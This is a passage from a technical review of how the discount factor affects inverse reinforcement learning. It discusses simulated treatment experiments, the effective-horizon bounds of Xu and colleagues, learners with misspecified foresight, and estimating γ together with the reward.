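A cumulative reward is hard to interpret without the discount factor used to compute it. Suppose one policy earns 1 point at each of 20 steps, and another earns nothing for ten steps and then 3 points at each of the last ten. The second policy has the higher total without discounting, 30 to 20, but the first has the higher total at a discount factor of 0.9.

| Scoring | Steady policy | Late policy |
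|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 20 | 30 |
| γ = 0.99 | 18.2 | 25.9 |
| γ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.006 |

An expert with γ_E = 0.5 would choose the steady policy. If researchers then scored the policies without discounting, a learner that chose the late policy would appear to beat the expert. Scoring with γ_E measures how well a policy serves the expert's aims, whereas scoring with a different γ_L can favour the learner, which chose its policy to do well at γ_L.

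The report also has to give the weights used for scoring. Totals computed with weights of −0.7 and −0.3 aren't comparable with totals computed with −0.3 and −0.7, even in the same simulator. Scoring a policy with the learner's own recovered weights would test only how well the learner planned.

Anyone reporting action agreement has to specify which states were tested. A test on the expert's trajectories covers only the states the expert visited. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) define the loss as the value lost under the true reward and true discount factor, but in their experiments they count the states where the policy's action differs from the expert's. Each state counts once, regardless of how often the expert visits it or how much the error reduces value.

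Finally, readers need to know whether the policy that produced the score was trained alongside the reward or on it afterwards, and whether it always takes its preferred action or samples actions from its probabilities. In the maze, the first choice made the difference between −5.05 and −30.7. For the 80% doctor, the second makes the difference between 80% and 68%.

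## Simulated experts with a known discount factor: the treatment experiment

Bica and colleagues turned their cancer example into a simulation, an early test of IRL at more than one discount factor, and presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. They trained simulated doctors at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, gave the doctors' records to five learners, and scored each recovered policy by cumulative reward and action agreement.

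### Learning from a fixed set of records

Abbeel and Ng's projection method needs a simulator to try out each new policy, but a hospital has only the records of past patients. Counterfactual IRL, the method of Bica and colleagues, instead uses predictions of what would have happened under treatments the patients didn't get.

A neural network learns these predictions from the records. For an action a and a history h, which contains all of the patient's past measurements and treatments, it estimates

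φ(h,a) = E[next measurements if the doctor takes action a, given h]

These predicted outcomes are the features, so the reward is w·φ(h,a). A second network learns the feature expectations of any candidate policy. It uses the same recursion that the two-step estimator applies only to the expert's policy, except that the next state is now the old history plus the action and its predicted outcome. A third network finds the best policy for the current weights. The projection loop runs for up to 50 rounds and returns the weights from the round whose policy had feature expectations closest to the expert's.

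The projection method uses the weights only as a search direction, so no theorem guarantees that they resemble the expert's. Bica and colleagues instead use their experiments to support the claim that the two are similar.

The way doctors choose whom to treat can bias the predictions. Suppose they mostly treat patients whose tumours have been growing for several visits, and these patients are also more likely to develop severe side effects. A simple comparison of treated and untreated patients would then make the treatment look more harmful than it is. To correct for this, the prediction network summarises each patient's history in a form that reveals as little as possible about which treatment the patient got.

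The correction relies on three assumptions. Consistency means a treated patient's recorded outcome is the outcome that treatment would produce. Overlap means the doctor has some chance of taking each action after any history, which rules out a fully deterministic expert. No hidden confounders means the record contains everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. The last two hold in the simulation because the doctors choose partly at random and look only at recorded measurements.

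If the model mispredicts a treatment's effects, the learner infers the wrong weights. Suppose a doctor is indifferent about a treatment that shrinks the tumour by 0.2 and raises side effects by 0.1. The doctor must then weight side effects twice as heavily as the tumour. If the model instead predicted that side effects would rise by 0.2, the learner would infer equal weights. A wrong discount factor distorts the weights in the same way.

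### The simulated patients and doctors

Each patient has a tumour volume that starts near 30 and a side-effect score that starts near 2. If n is the number of treatments at the last five visits, the next measurements are

tumour = average of the last five + 2.5 − 2.5n + noise

side effects = average of the last five − 5 + 0.5n + noise

One treatment in every five visits therefore keeps the tumour steady. The second equation probably contains a misprint, because it makes side effects fall even with n = 5, whereas Bica and colleagues describe them as rising with treatment and falling without it.

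A record ends when the tumour disappears or reaches 50, when side effects reach 15, or after 20 visits. The three pairs of weights on tumour and side effects were (−0.3, −0.7), (−0.7, −0.3) and (−0.5, −0.5). Combining each pair with each of two discount factors gives six experts. Bica and colleagues trained each expert by Q-learning, made its choices partly random, and sampled 10,000 patient records from it.

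Bica and colleagues compared counterfactual IRL with four other methods. MB(h) also uses predicted outcomes and the full history, but its prediction network doesn't correct for the doctor's choice of whom to treat. MB(x) is similar but uses only the current measurements. DSFN, a 2019 method by Donghun Lee and colleagues, estimates feature expectations directly from recorded transitions, and works poorly unless its first policy is close to the expert's. DSFN(h) is Bica and colleagues' extension of DSFN to use histories.

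### Recovered weights and scores

Bica and colleagues show recovered weights for only one of the six experts, the one with γ = 0.99 and weights of −0.3 and −0.7. They trained each learner ten times. Counterfactual IRL came closest to the true weights. MB(h) recovered the correct order, but its weights varied much more between runs, and MB(x) failed to recover the true weights. The features in DSFN are the internal values of a neural network, so its weights can't be interpreted.

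For the other five experts, the evidence is the policies' scores. This table gives the mean cumulative reward over 1,000 simulated patients, where closer to zero is better.

| γ | Weights (tumour, side effects) | Expert | Counterfactual IRL | DSFN(h) | DSFN | MB(h) | MB(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.3, −0.7 | −2.72 | −2.89 | −3.31 | −3.56 | −3.23 | −3.78 |
| 0.99 | −0.7, −0.3 | −3.61 | −3.92 | −4.33 | −4.32 | −4.10 | −4.42 |
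| 0.99 | −0.5, −0.5 | −2.81 | −3.41 | −3.60 | −3.77 | −4.63 | −4.90 |
| 0.5 | −0.3, −0.7 | −2.65 | −2.79 | −3.95 | −4.11 | −4.43 | −4.51 |
| 0.5 | −0.7, −0.3 | −2.36 | −2.91 | −3.05 | −3.07 | −3.54 | −4.53 |
| 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −3.97 | −4.27 | −4.61 | −4.67 | −4.35 | −4.54 |

The second table gives action agreement with the same experts.

| γ | Weights (tumour, side effects) | Counterfactual IRL | DSFN(h) | DSFN | MB(h) | MB(x) |
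|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.3, −0.7 | 81.8% | 76.3% | 75.4% | 77.8% | 62.5% |
| 0.99 | −0.7, −0.3 | 75.5% | 67.5% | 68.4% | 70.2% | 61.4% |
| 0.99 | −0.5, −0.5 | 83.7% | 80.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% | 54.6% |
| 0.5 | −0.3, −0.7 | 89.5% | 80.4% | 80.2% | 66.3% | 52.4% |
| 0.5 | −0.7, −0.3 | 73.2% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 70.2% | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | 80.4% | 70.2% | 69.8% | 75.6% | 71.8% |

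Counterfactual IRL has the best score in every row of both tables. Its lead over MB(h) ranges from 3 to 23 percentage points of agreement and mostly reflects correcting for how the doctor chooses whom to treat. Using the history helps the prediction-based methods a great deal, since MB(h) beats MB(x) in every row, but makes little difference to DSFN in five of the six rows.

The standard errors are at most 0.07 for reward and 0.81 points for agreement. They account only for variation in which test patients were sampled. A learner retrained from scratch might score quite differently, as the spread in MB(h)'s weights suggests.

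In every row, the two scores rank the five methods in the same order, but a small gap on one score can be a large gap on the other. For the expert with γ = 0.5 and weights of −0.7 and −0.3, MB(h) and DSFN agree with the expert 70.2% and 70.8% of the time, a gap well within sampling error. Their cumulative rewards are −3.54 and −3.07, a gap of about eight standard errors. For the expert with γ = 0.5 and weights of −0.3 and −0.7, MB(h) agrees with the expert 14 percentage points more often than MB(x), but its cumulative reward is only 0.08 higher.

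Comparisons between rows are less reliable still. At γ = 0.99, counterfactual IRL agrees most often (83.7%) with the expert whose reward it recovers least accurately (an error of 0.60). This may be because random choices limit the agreement any policy can reach, and that limit can differ between experts.

### Comparing the two discount factors

On average, counterfactual IRL does about equally well at both discount factors. Its mean agreement is 80.3% at γ = 0.99 and 81.0% at γ = 0.5, and its mean shortfall from the expert's cumulative reward is 0.36 and 0.33, respectively. The other methods' mean shortfalls range from 0.70 to 1.32 at γ = 0.99 and from 0.88 to 1.53 at γ = 0.5.

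Bica and colleagues assume that the learner knows the expert's discount factor, so γ_L equals γ_E in every row. Moving from 0.99 to 0.5 changes the expert, the records and the learner together, so the results don't show that the discount factor makes no difference. To test the effect of a wrong discount factor, they could have given the records of the γ = 0.5 doctors to a learner set to 0.99.

The rewards at γ = 0.5 are also hard to interpret. The features run from 0 to 1 and the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, so no single reward is below −1, and a total discounted at 0.5 can't be below −2. Every total in those rows is below −2, so they must have been calculated with a different discount factor or with no discounting, and they don't measure what the γ = 0.5 doctors were trying to maximise.

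The two simulated doctors probably differ in something besides γ, such as how well the Q-learning worked or how random their choices were. With weights of −0.7 and −0.3, the short-sighted doctor earned −2.36 and the far-sighted one −3.61. If both totals use little or no discounting, the far-sighted doctor should have done at least about as well as the short-sighted one, because its objective was close to those totals.

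The discount factor has little effect in this simulation because, as explained earlier, an extra treatment changes both measurements in the same proportion at every later visit. If the treatment effects in the equations are right, and the tumour measurement runs from 0 to 50 and the side-effect measurement from 0 to 15, an extra treatment lowers the rescaled tumour by 0.05 and raises the rescaled side effects by 0.033 at the next visit. With tumour and side-effect weights of −0.7 and −0.3, or of −0.5 and −0.5, the reduction in the tumour outweighs the added side effects at every later visit, so treating is better at any γ. With weights of −0.3 and −0.7, the added side effects outweigh the reduction in the tumour, so waiting is better at any γ.

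What can change this is the end of the record. All the rewards are negative, so a record that ends early stops the losses. It takes roughly ten visits of constant treatment to shrink a typical tumour to nothing, and a saving that far off keeps 90% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only 0.1% at γ = 0.5. A far-sighted doctor thus has a reason to treat that a short-sighted one hardly has. (Letting the tumour reach 50 stops the losses too, which is presumably not what anyone intended.)

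This also makes treating at every visit an obvious baseline for two of the three weight settings. The tables don't include it, so we can't tell how much of the 70–80% agreement required learning anything about the patient.

### Later tests

In *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021) ran counterfactual IRL in a different simulator, which models sepsis with 1,440 states and eight treatment combinations. They gave the learners the simulator's exact transition probabilities, so prediction errors did not affect the results. The true reward was linear in one version of the simulator, while in the other it was highest when measurements such as heart rate were in the normal range, which a linear reward can't represent. Their own method computes the reward by adding up a separate curve for each measurement.

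| True reward | γ | Expert | Counterfactual IRL | Chang and colleagues' additive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9 | 1.708 | 1.629 | 1.682 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.341 | 0.344 |
| Curved | 0.9 | −0.883 | −7.637 | −0.894 |
| Curved | 0.5 | −0.356 | −1.111 | −0.357 |

Counterfactual IRL comes within 5% of the expert when the reward is linear, but when the reward is curved it does far worse than the expert at both discount factors, even though it uses the right γ. This is a serious limitation because doctors want most measurements to stay in a middle range. Bica and colleagues had suggested using non-linear functions of the predicted outcomes as features, which could help if someone knows the right functions in advance.

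Chang and colleagues also measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards, after putting them on a common scale. The distance was larger at γ = 0.5 in all seven cases where they report it for both discount factors. The clearest example is a linear version of their method on the linear reward. Its policy came within 1% of the expert's cumulative reward at both discount factors, but the distance rose from 0.016 to 0.343, and the inferred effect of glucose had the wrong sign.

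A short-sighted expert's choices may carry less information about slow consequences. Another possible explanation is that the simulations used a formula that omits the discount factor. Their method builds on adversarial IRL, whose score contains the shaping term γh(s′) − h(s), but the formula they print for their version has h(s′) − h(s). This is correct for their hospital data, where they set γ to 1. In the simulations, it would make the inferred reward off by (1−γ)h(s′), which is a tenth of h(s′) at γ = 0.9 and half of it at γ = 0.5 (though h is usually smaller at the lower γ).

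*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption of no hidden confounders. In one example, doctors give one treatment to patients with low blood pressure and another to everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but the record omits blood pressure, a standard learner infers that the second treatment is better and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time.

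They then hid measurements from a learner in a simulator of brain-tumour chemotherapy with 30 monthly decisions. Action agreement was 93.7% when the learner lacked one minor measurement, 91.7% when it had only the time and two tissue measurements, and 87.9% when it had only the time. High agreement can therefore mean little, because the simulated doctors mostly follow a schedule that a learner can largely match without seeing any tumour measurements.

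As a remedy, Benac and colleagues add the smallest patient-specific changes to the reward that make the doctors' choices look optimal. This raises agreement to between 96% and 98%, which is unsurprising because the method can adjust 20 numbers per patient to fit 30 decisions. The size of the changes is more informative because it grows from 0.54 to 0.91 to 1.65 as more information goes missing, so researchers can use it as a sign that a record is incomplete. The remedy doesn't repair the shared reward, which the method fits to the incomplete record first and then leaves unchanged. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats learning from experts under hidden confounding as a separate problem, where the learner needs a causal diagram in addition to the records.

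More recent methods also use information that counterfactual IRL does not use. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) learns from both failed and successful courses of treatment, and gives most weight to the decisions where the two differ most among patients with similar initial risk. Similar decisions get similar weight whether they come early or late, whereas discounted feature totals weight the decision at step t by γ^t, so later decisions count less.

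### One set of records, three discount factors

None of these simulations keeps the records fixed and changes only γ_L. Van der Laan and colleagues made that comparison with data on what workers do when they fall ill. The workers choose whether to go to work and whether to see a physician. Working without seeing a physician has reward 0 by assumption, and λ is 1. The other rewards on falling ill are then as follows.

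| Choice | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and see a physician | −1.51 | −1.32 | −1.05 |
| Stay home, no physician | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Stay home and see a physician | −1.56 | −1.09 | −0.40 |

Without a physician, the 95% confidence interval for staying home runs from −0.08 to 0.43 at γ = 0.90, which is consistent with no difference from working. At γ = 0.99 it runs from 0.35 to 1.37, and staying home looks clearly better than working. Each interval accounts for sampling error at one discount factor but not for uncertainty about the discount factor, which matters more here. For someone seeing a physician, staying home is slightly worse than working at γ = 0.90 but much better at γ = 0.99.

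One comparison barely changes with γ. The reward for both staying home and seeing a physician is lower than the sum of the two separate rewards by 0.23 at γ = 0.90 and by 0.21 at γ = 0.99. This is probably because the two choices' effects on the future are roughly additive, so subtracting the separate rewards from the combined one cancels them and leaves almost nothing for γ to multiply.

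## Simulations in which the learner and the expert use different discount factors

In the treatment simulation, every learner used the expert's discount factor. Xu and colleagues instead kept the expert at γ_E = 0.99 and gave the learner lower values. They report that when demonstrations are scarce, a learner with γ_L below γ_E finds a policy closer to the expert's than a learner with γ_L = γ_E does.

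The idea comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. An agent with little data can overfit, mistaking accidents in its sample for real patterns. These errors add up over a long planning horizon, so shortening the horizon can limit them. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several standard algorithms, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty against overfitting. How much it helped depended on the size and distribution of the data. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives an error bound for learning from a fixed dataset. One part of the bound grows with the discount factor and the other shrinks, and a small or patchy dataset favours a lower discount factor.

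In both papers the reward stays the same when the discount factor changes, whereas an IRL learner fits a new reward at each γ_L, and that reward can partly or wholly make up for the wrong discount factor.

### A bound with two opposing terms

Xu and colleagues assume an expert who always takes the best action, and a learner who sees N of the expert's decisions. The learner finds a reward that fits those decisions at γ_L, then computes the best policy for that reward, also at γ_L. The loss is how much less this policy is worth than the expert's, under the true reward and γ_E, from the worst starting state. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, Theorem 4.1 puts the following limit on the loss, with probability at least 1−δ:

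loss ≤ 2R_max/(1−γ_L)² × √( log(|S||Π|/2δ) / 2N ) + R_max(γ_E−γ_L) / ((1−γ_E)(1−γ_L))

Here |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ_L.

The first term covers errors in the reward caused by having few decisions, and it falls as N grows and rises with γ_L. The second term is the loss from planning with too short a horizon. It equals R_max times the difference between the two planning horizons, 1/(1−γ_E) − 1/(1−γ_L), and disappears when γ_L equals γ_E. An intermediate γ_L should therefore be best, and the best value should rise with more data.

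The bound is too large to help choose γ_L. With γ_E = 0.99 and R_max = 1, no policy can lose more than 100. At γ_L = 0.9, the second term alone is 100 − 10 = 90. At γ_L = 0.99, the second term is zero, but on a grid with 100 states, 100 observed decisions and δ = 0.05, the first term is at least 3,700. Even if only one policy could be optimal, which makes the first term as small as possible, the bound's lowest value would be 99.3, at γ_L ≈ 0.26.

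The second term also doesn't describe an IRL learner, because it is the loss from using the true reward with the wrong discount factor, whereas the learner fits a different reward. A learner that has seen the expert act in every state can assign a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each state and 0 to all other actions. It then copies the expert exactly at any γ_L, so its loss is zero, although the bound allows a loss of up to 90.

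The proof also has problems. Suppose the learner wrongly believes that the expert would take action a in state s. The learner's reward for a can then be off by as much as the expert would lose by taking a once. That loss depends on the expert's discount factor, γ_E, and can reach R_max/(1−γ_E). Xu and colleagues give this limit in their Theorem 4.4, but in the next step they use the learner's discount factor, γ_L, instead. Using γ_E there changes (1−γ_L)² in the first term to (1−γ_L)(1−γ_E).

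This correction removes most of the trade-off. If |Π| is constant, the corrected bound is linear in the learner's planning horizon, so its minimum is at γ_L = 0 or γ_L = γ_E. On the 100-state grid, the minimum is at γ_L = 0 until the learner has seen about 140,000 decisions. An intermediate γ_L can minimize the bound only if |Π| grows with γ_L.

The proof of Theorem 4.4 must also show that some reward fits the data at γ_L and is close to the true reward. To show this, Xu and colleagues invert a matrix with a row for every state-action pair but a column only for every state, and such a matrix generally has no inverse. The claim itself can also be false when γ_L differs from γ_E. Suppose the expert gives up 1 point now to get 3 points at the next step. At γ_L = 0, any reward that fits this choice must give the expert's action at least as many points immediately as the alternative. Such a reward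 differs from the true one by at least half a point for at least one of the two actions, however much data the learner has.

The first term also doesn't describe the errors this learner would make. The expert is deterministic, and the learner assigns to each state the action it has seen there most often, so it can be wrong about the expert's action only in states it hasn't seen. The appendix also derives a version of this term that grows with √N, whereas the version in the main text shrinks. The theorem is therefore better read as a hypothesis for the experiments to test than as an explanation of their results.

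### Does a higher discount factor allow more policies?

Xu and colleagues argue in their Theorem 4.5 that |Π|, the number of policies that can be optimal, grows with γ. They claim that only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, that every policy that can be optimal at one discount factor can also be optimal at any higher one, and that |Π| becomes very large as γ approaches 1. They consider only rewards under which each state has a single best immediate action.

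That condition isn't enough, because a reward of 1 for a policy's own actions and 0 for all others satisfies it and makes that policy optimal at every γ. Every deterministic policy can therefore be made optimal at γ = 0, just as at γ = 0.99.

The claim requires the stronger condition that all the rewards under consideration share the same best immediate action in each state. For example, suppose waiting always has a higher immediate reward than treating. A doctor with γ = 0 will then always wait, while a more patient doctor may treat for the later benefits. But under this condition, a learner with γ_L = 0 has only one possible policy, regardless of the data.

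One of the two algorithms in the experiments is Ng and Russell's linear program, which gives each state a single reward whatever the action. Its condition for the expert's policy to be optimal was

(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Since R can be any list of rewards, (I − γP)⁻¹R can be any list of values V. A policy is therefore optimal for some reward if and only if some V satisfies (P − P_a)V ≥ 0, a condition that doesn't contain γ. Apart from the limits on the size of the reward, the linear program can produce the same policies at every γ_L above zero. If a low γ_L helps this algorithm, it must do so for some reason other than reducing the set of policies.

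### The grid experiments

Xu and colleagues tested both algorithms on four tasks in which an agent moves around a grid. The agent has nine actions, and 10% of its moves go in a random direction.

| Task | Size | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of 4 random goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of 6 random goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 on squares with an object, depending on its outer colour |
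| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1 near objects of both colours, −1 near only the second colour, otherwise 0 |

For each task they generated 10 random environments and varied the number of expert decisions. They ran the linear program with different values of γ_L and kept γ_E at 0.99. The other algorithm was the older, trajectory-based form of maximum entropy IRL. It has no discounting, so they varied the number of steps it looked ahead, while the expert looked ahead 20 steps. They scored each learned policy by counting the states, including unseen ones, in which it chose a different action from the expert.

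With limited data, errors generally fell to a minimum as γ_L rose from near zero, then climbed steeply before γ_L reached 0.99. The best γ_L was below the expert's discount factor in all four tasks, at every amount of data and for both algorithms. With plentiful data, the linear program made few errors at low γ_L and more as γ_L rose. Because it has a separate reward for every state, it could match the expert's actions state by state with a short horizon. Maximum entropy IRL had to build its reward from a few features, so it still needed a moderate horizon.

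The best γ_L was high when data were scarcest, dropped sharply as data increased, and then rose slowly, whereas the theorem would suggest that it only rises with more data. Xu and colleagues explain the high starting value by extrapolation. A few moves towards a goal show that the goal is valuable, and a learner with a long horizon can use this to choose actions in squares it has never seen. This is plausible, but the bound doesn't account for the benefit, since its first term only rises with γ_L.

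The experimental setup may have favoured short horizons. The linear program requires the expert's next state, and Xu and colleagues treated the expert's future as ending at any state the learner had not seen. If the learner has seen a random half of the states, the future used to fit the reward lasts about two steps on average, even at γ_L = 0.99. But the learner then plans with that reward across the whole grid at γ_L. At a high γ_L, it therefore fits the reward over a short future and uses it over a long one. Lowering γ_L reduces this mismatch, so the mismatch could account for part of the rise in errors without any change in the set of possible policies.

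For maximum entropy IRL, Xu and colleagues drew new demonstrations for every horizon while keeping the total number of decisions constant. They did this to avoid the bias from cutting long trajectories into pieces, but someone with a fixed set of hospital records can't draw new demonstrations. With 100 decisions, a five-step learner got 20 short trajectories from random starting points, while a 20-step learner got five. The short-horizon learner may have done better partly because its data covered the grid more evenly.

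### Choosing a discount factor by cross-validation

In practice nobody can count errors over all states, because the expert's choices in unseen states are unknown. Xu and colleagues therefore tested cross-validation, which uses only the recorded decisions. They put 80% of the decisions in a training set and kept 20% for validation. They drew 20 values of γ_L at random between 0 and γ_E, learned a reward with each from the training set, and chose the value whose policy made the fewest errors on the validation set.

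For comparison, they also chose γ_L with an "oracle" that learned from all the recorded decisions and could check its policy in every state. Cross-validation produced almost the same number of errors as the oracle in all four tasks, and clearly fewer than the true discount factor. If the goal is only to imitate the expert, this supports tuning γ_L even when γ_E is known.

The procedure could not have selected a value above γ_E, because it didn't try any. Choosing candidates this way also requires knowing γ_E, so a user who didn't know it would have to search the whole range from 0 to 1. If 20 candidates were spread evenly over that range, about half would have a planning horizon of two steps or less, and only about two would have a horizon longer than ten.

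Cross-validation doesn't estimate the expert's discount factor, and a learner can match the expert's actions with the wrong weights, as the treatment example showed. Suppose a doctor with γ_E = 0.99 treats half the time, the benefit arrives five steps after the side effects, and cross-validation selects γ_L = 0.8. The learner then overstates the benefit's relative weight by a factor of (0.99/0.8)⁵, or about 2.9. Xu and colleagues scored only actions, so they didn't measure how far the learned rewards were from the true ones.

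### Learners that overestimate the expert's foresight

When the expert is human, the learner's discount factor, γ_L, is more likely to be too high than too low. Several simulations have tested learners with a higher discount factor than the expert's, but most evaluate the recovered reward rather than the resulting actions.

Shah and colleagues simulated experts with several biases on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. The myopic expert planned only a few steps ahead. The naive hyperbolic expert could give in to a small reward on the way to a larger one. They also made a softmax version of each expert. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent collected by planning optimally with the inferred reward.

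| Expert | Exact planner, assumes optimal expert | Neural planner, assumes optimal expert | Neural planner, assumes softmax expert | Neural planner, learns the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Myopic | 87.5% | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Naive hyperbolic | 96.1% | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Softmax | 8.7% | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Softmax, myopic | 83.4% | 77.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
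| Softmax, naive hyperbolic | 47.7% | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |

With the exact planner, treating a myopic expert as optimal reduced performance by about 11 percentage points, while treating a softmax expert as optimal reduced it by 89. In these grids, a wrong assumption about noise could therefore reduce performance far more than a wrong assumption about foresight. The two errors also interact, since the same planner did much better when the softmax expert was also myopic.

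The effect of ignoring myopia may look small because the scoring is lenient. Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent can do nearly as well as possible if it knows only which square is best. A learner could therefore get the relative values of the other six squares quite wrong and still score well.

In the last column, the learner first trained on 7,000 grids where it knew both the reward and the expert's policy. This helped with the softmax myopic expert but not with the purely myopic one. For an optimal expert, replacing the exact planner with a neural network lowered performance by 11 points, which in many cases was more than learning the bias gained. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends this idea by training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, however suboptimal. It avoids choosing a discount factor, but it needs examples from similar experts whose rewards are already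 known, and for doctors those rewards are what the researcher is trying to find.

Hong and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with the waypoint grids described earlier. The distant goal was worth 3, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner chose the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4, while assuming the expert was more far-sighted than it really was. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the difference between the expert's policy and the assumed one, and small differences never caused large errors.

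They also prove a bound on the expected squared error in the weights:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's policy and the assumed one, averaged over the states the expert visits. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around the best weights. The proof requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in the weights. Roughly, this means that no action can become less attractive as a weight rises and then more attractive again.

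For two softmax experts who differ only in their discount factors, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence D is at most 2|A|R_max times the difference in planning horizons, where |A| is the number of actions. This bound is loose here. With discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, five actions and R_max = 1, it allows D to be as large as 400, but a D of 5 already means that the learner's model typically gives the expert's choices a probability about 150 times too low. The second term of the bound by Xu and colleagues contains the same difference in horizons and is equally loose.

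The optimism also depends on the learner having only one unknown to infer, the goal's value, which Hong and colleagues assume can be identified from the data. When the reward is unrestricted, as in Skalse and Abate's example of the detour, a small error in γ can have unlimited consequences. Hong and colleagues also prove that, with continuous actions, a tiny change in the expert's policy can cause a very large error in the reward if the change falls exactly on the recorded actions, though they regard this case as contrived. Their further tests in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, included some with data from ten people. These tests covered false beliefs about physics, experts who were still learning and the errors of real players, but not a simulated discount factor.

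*Human irrationality* (2021) represents biases as changes to the equation for Q, which also contains the discount factor. It finds that if a learner wrongly assumes the expert is rational, it can end up further from the true reward than its initial guess. When the learner models the bias correctly, the same irrational behaviour can reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour would.

Some errors about the expert, such as a wrong temperature, are easier to tolerate than a wrong discount factor. A wrong temperature only rescales the reward, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the learned reward then works about as well in a new environment as the expert's own behaviour would. Rescaling the reward can't correct for a wrong γ. In the treatment example, the learner would have to give the benefit a different weight at each delay.

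An expert's short-sighted behaviour also limits what a learner can infer about its rewards. In a bachelor's thesis, *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, Zatezalo (2023) applied maximum entropy IRL to experts in a 6 × 6 grid with a small, a medium and a large reward, of which the large one was the most delayed. An expert with γ_E = 0.995 reached the large reward in 46% of its trajectories, compared with 9% for an expert with γ_E = 0.9. The learner recovered the large reward only when γ_E was above 0.95.

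### Later tests of limited foresight

Some methods cut off the learner's horizon after a fixed number of steps. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests this on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot with tasks of 1,000 steps. A learner planning five steps ahead improved quickly but stalled at a score of about 1,100. A learner planning 20 steps ahead passed 3,000 after fewer than a million steps of practice, while one planning 100 steps ahead needed more than ten million. The learner had unlimited practice, so the shorter horizon saved computation and practice rather than making up for missing demonstrations.

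Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested cut-offs on real people in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. In one simulator, 52 participants crossed a road on foot, and in another, 47 overtook cars on a highway. The learners predicted actions in maps or traffic scenarios outside their training data.

| Method | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
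| One fixed, short depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies between states | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The fixed depth was 5 steps for crossing and 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds, for the highway. The fixed-depth method's advantage over standard adversarial IRL is consistent with the claim that less foresight can improve imitation. But Kim and colleagues also removed the shaping term from the limited-depth methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

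The result also doesn't show that people look only 2.4 seconds ahead, because all the limited-depth methods kept γ at 0.99 and used a learned estimate for the value of everything beyond the cut-off. If that estimate were exact, every depth would have the same target policy. The depths differ because the estimate is imperfect, so a short depth may help by changing how the learner handles its own errors. Kim and colleagues describe the inferred depth as a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting participants under time pressure.

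Changing the depth affected the predicted actions more clearly than the rewards. The rewards from the state-dependent method had an average correlation of about 0.75 with those from standard adversarial IRL in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. Repeated runs of a single method agreed only slightly better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for the highway. The participants' true rewards are unknown, so we can't tell from this agreement whether either method recovered them.

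Copying the actions directly gave the best predictions in both tasks, and a simple rule based on the time to a collision did equally well on the highway. So a researcher who only needs to predict actions in similar situations may not need a reward or a discount factor.

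## Estimating the discount factor together with the reward

A single expert's policy doesn't reveal γ_E if the reward is unrestricted. Abbring and Daljord start from the econometric form of this result. Once the learner fixes the reward of one action in every state, exactly one reward reproduces the expert's choices for each γ below 1. The learner can rule out some of these pairs of γ and reward by restricting the reward or by observing several experts who share the same reward.

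Choosing a γ_L that predicts well, for example by cross-validation, is easier than estimating γ_E, and the chosen value can be far below γ_E. An estimate of γ_E has to approach the true value as the amount of data grows, which is possible only if no other value fits the data equally well.

### Something that changes the future but not today's reward

Suppose a bus company's engines are new, one month old or worn. Each month, the company either keeps an engine, which then moves to the next age, or replaces it and has a new one the next month. New and one-month-old engines cost the same to run, and replacement costs the same at every age. With λ = 1, the company replaces 2.5% of new engines, 10% of one-month-old engines and 50% of worn ones.

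Keeping either of the younger engines costs the same this month, but keeping the one-month-old engine leaves the company with a worn one next month. The difference between the 2.5% and 10% probabilities of replacement therefore comes only from future costs. The difference in the log-odds of keeping over replacing is 3.66 − 2.20 = 1.47 (calculated from unrounded values).

The learner can also work out what that future is worth from the replacement rates. Replacing an engine has the same cost and the same result at every age, so the company replaces engines more often only when they are worth less. A one-month-old engine is worth log(0.50/0.10) = 1.61 more than a worn one. Hence 1.61γ = 1.47, which gives γ = 0.91 without the learner needing to know the running costs or the price of an engine.

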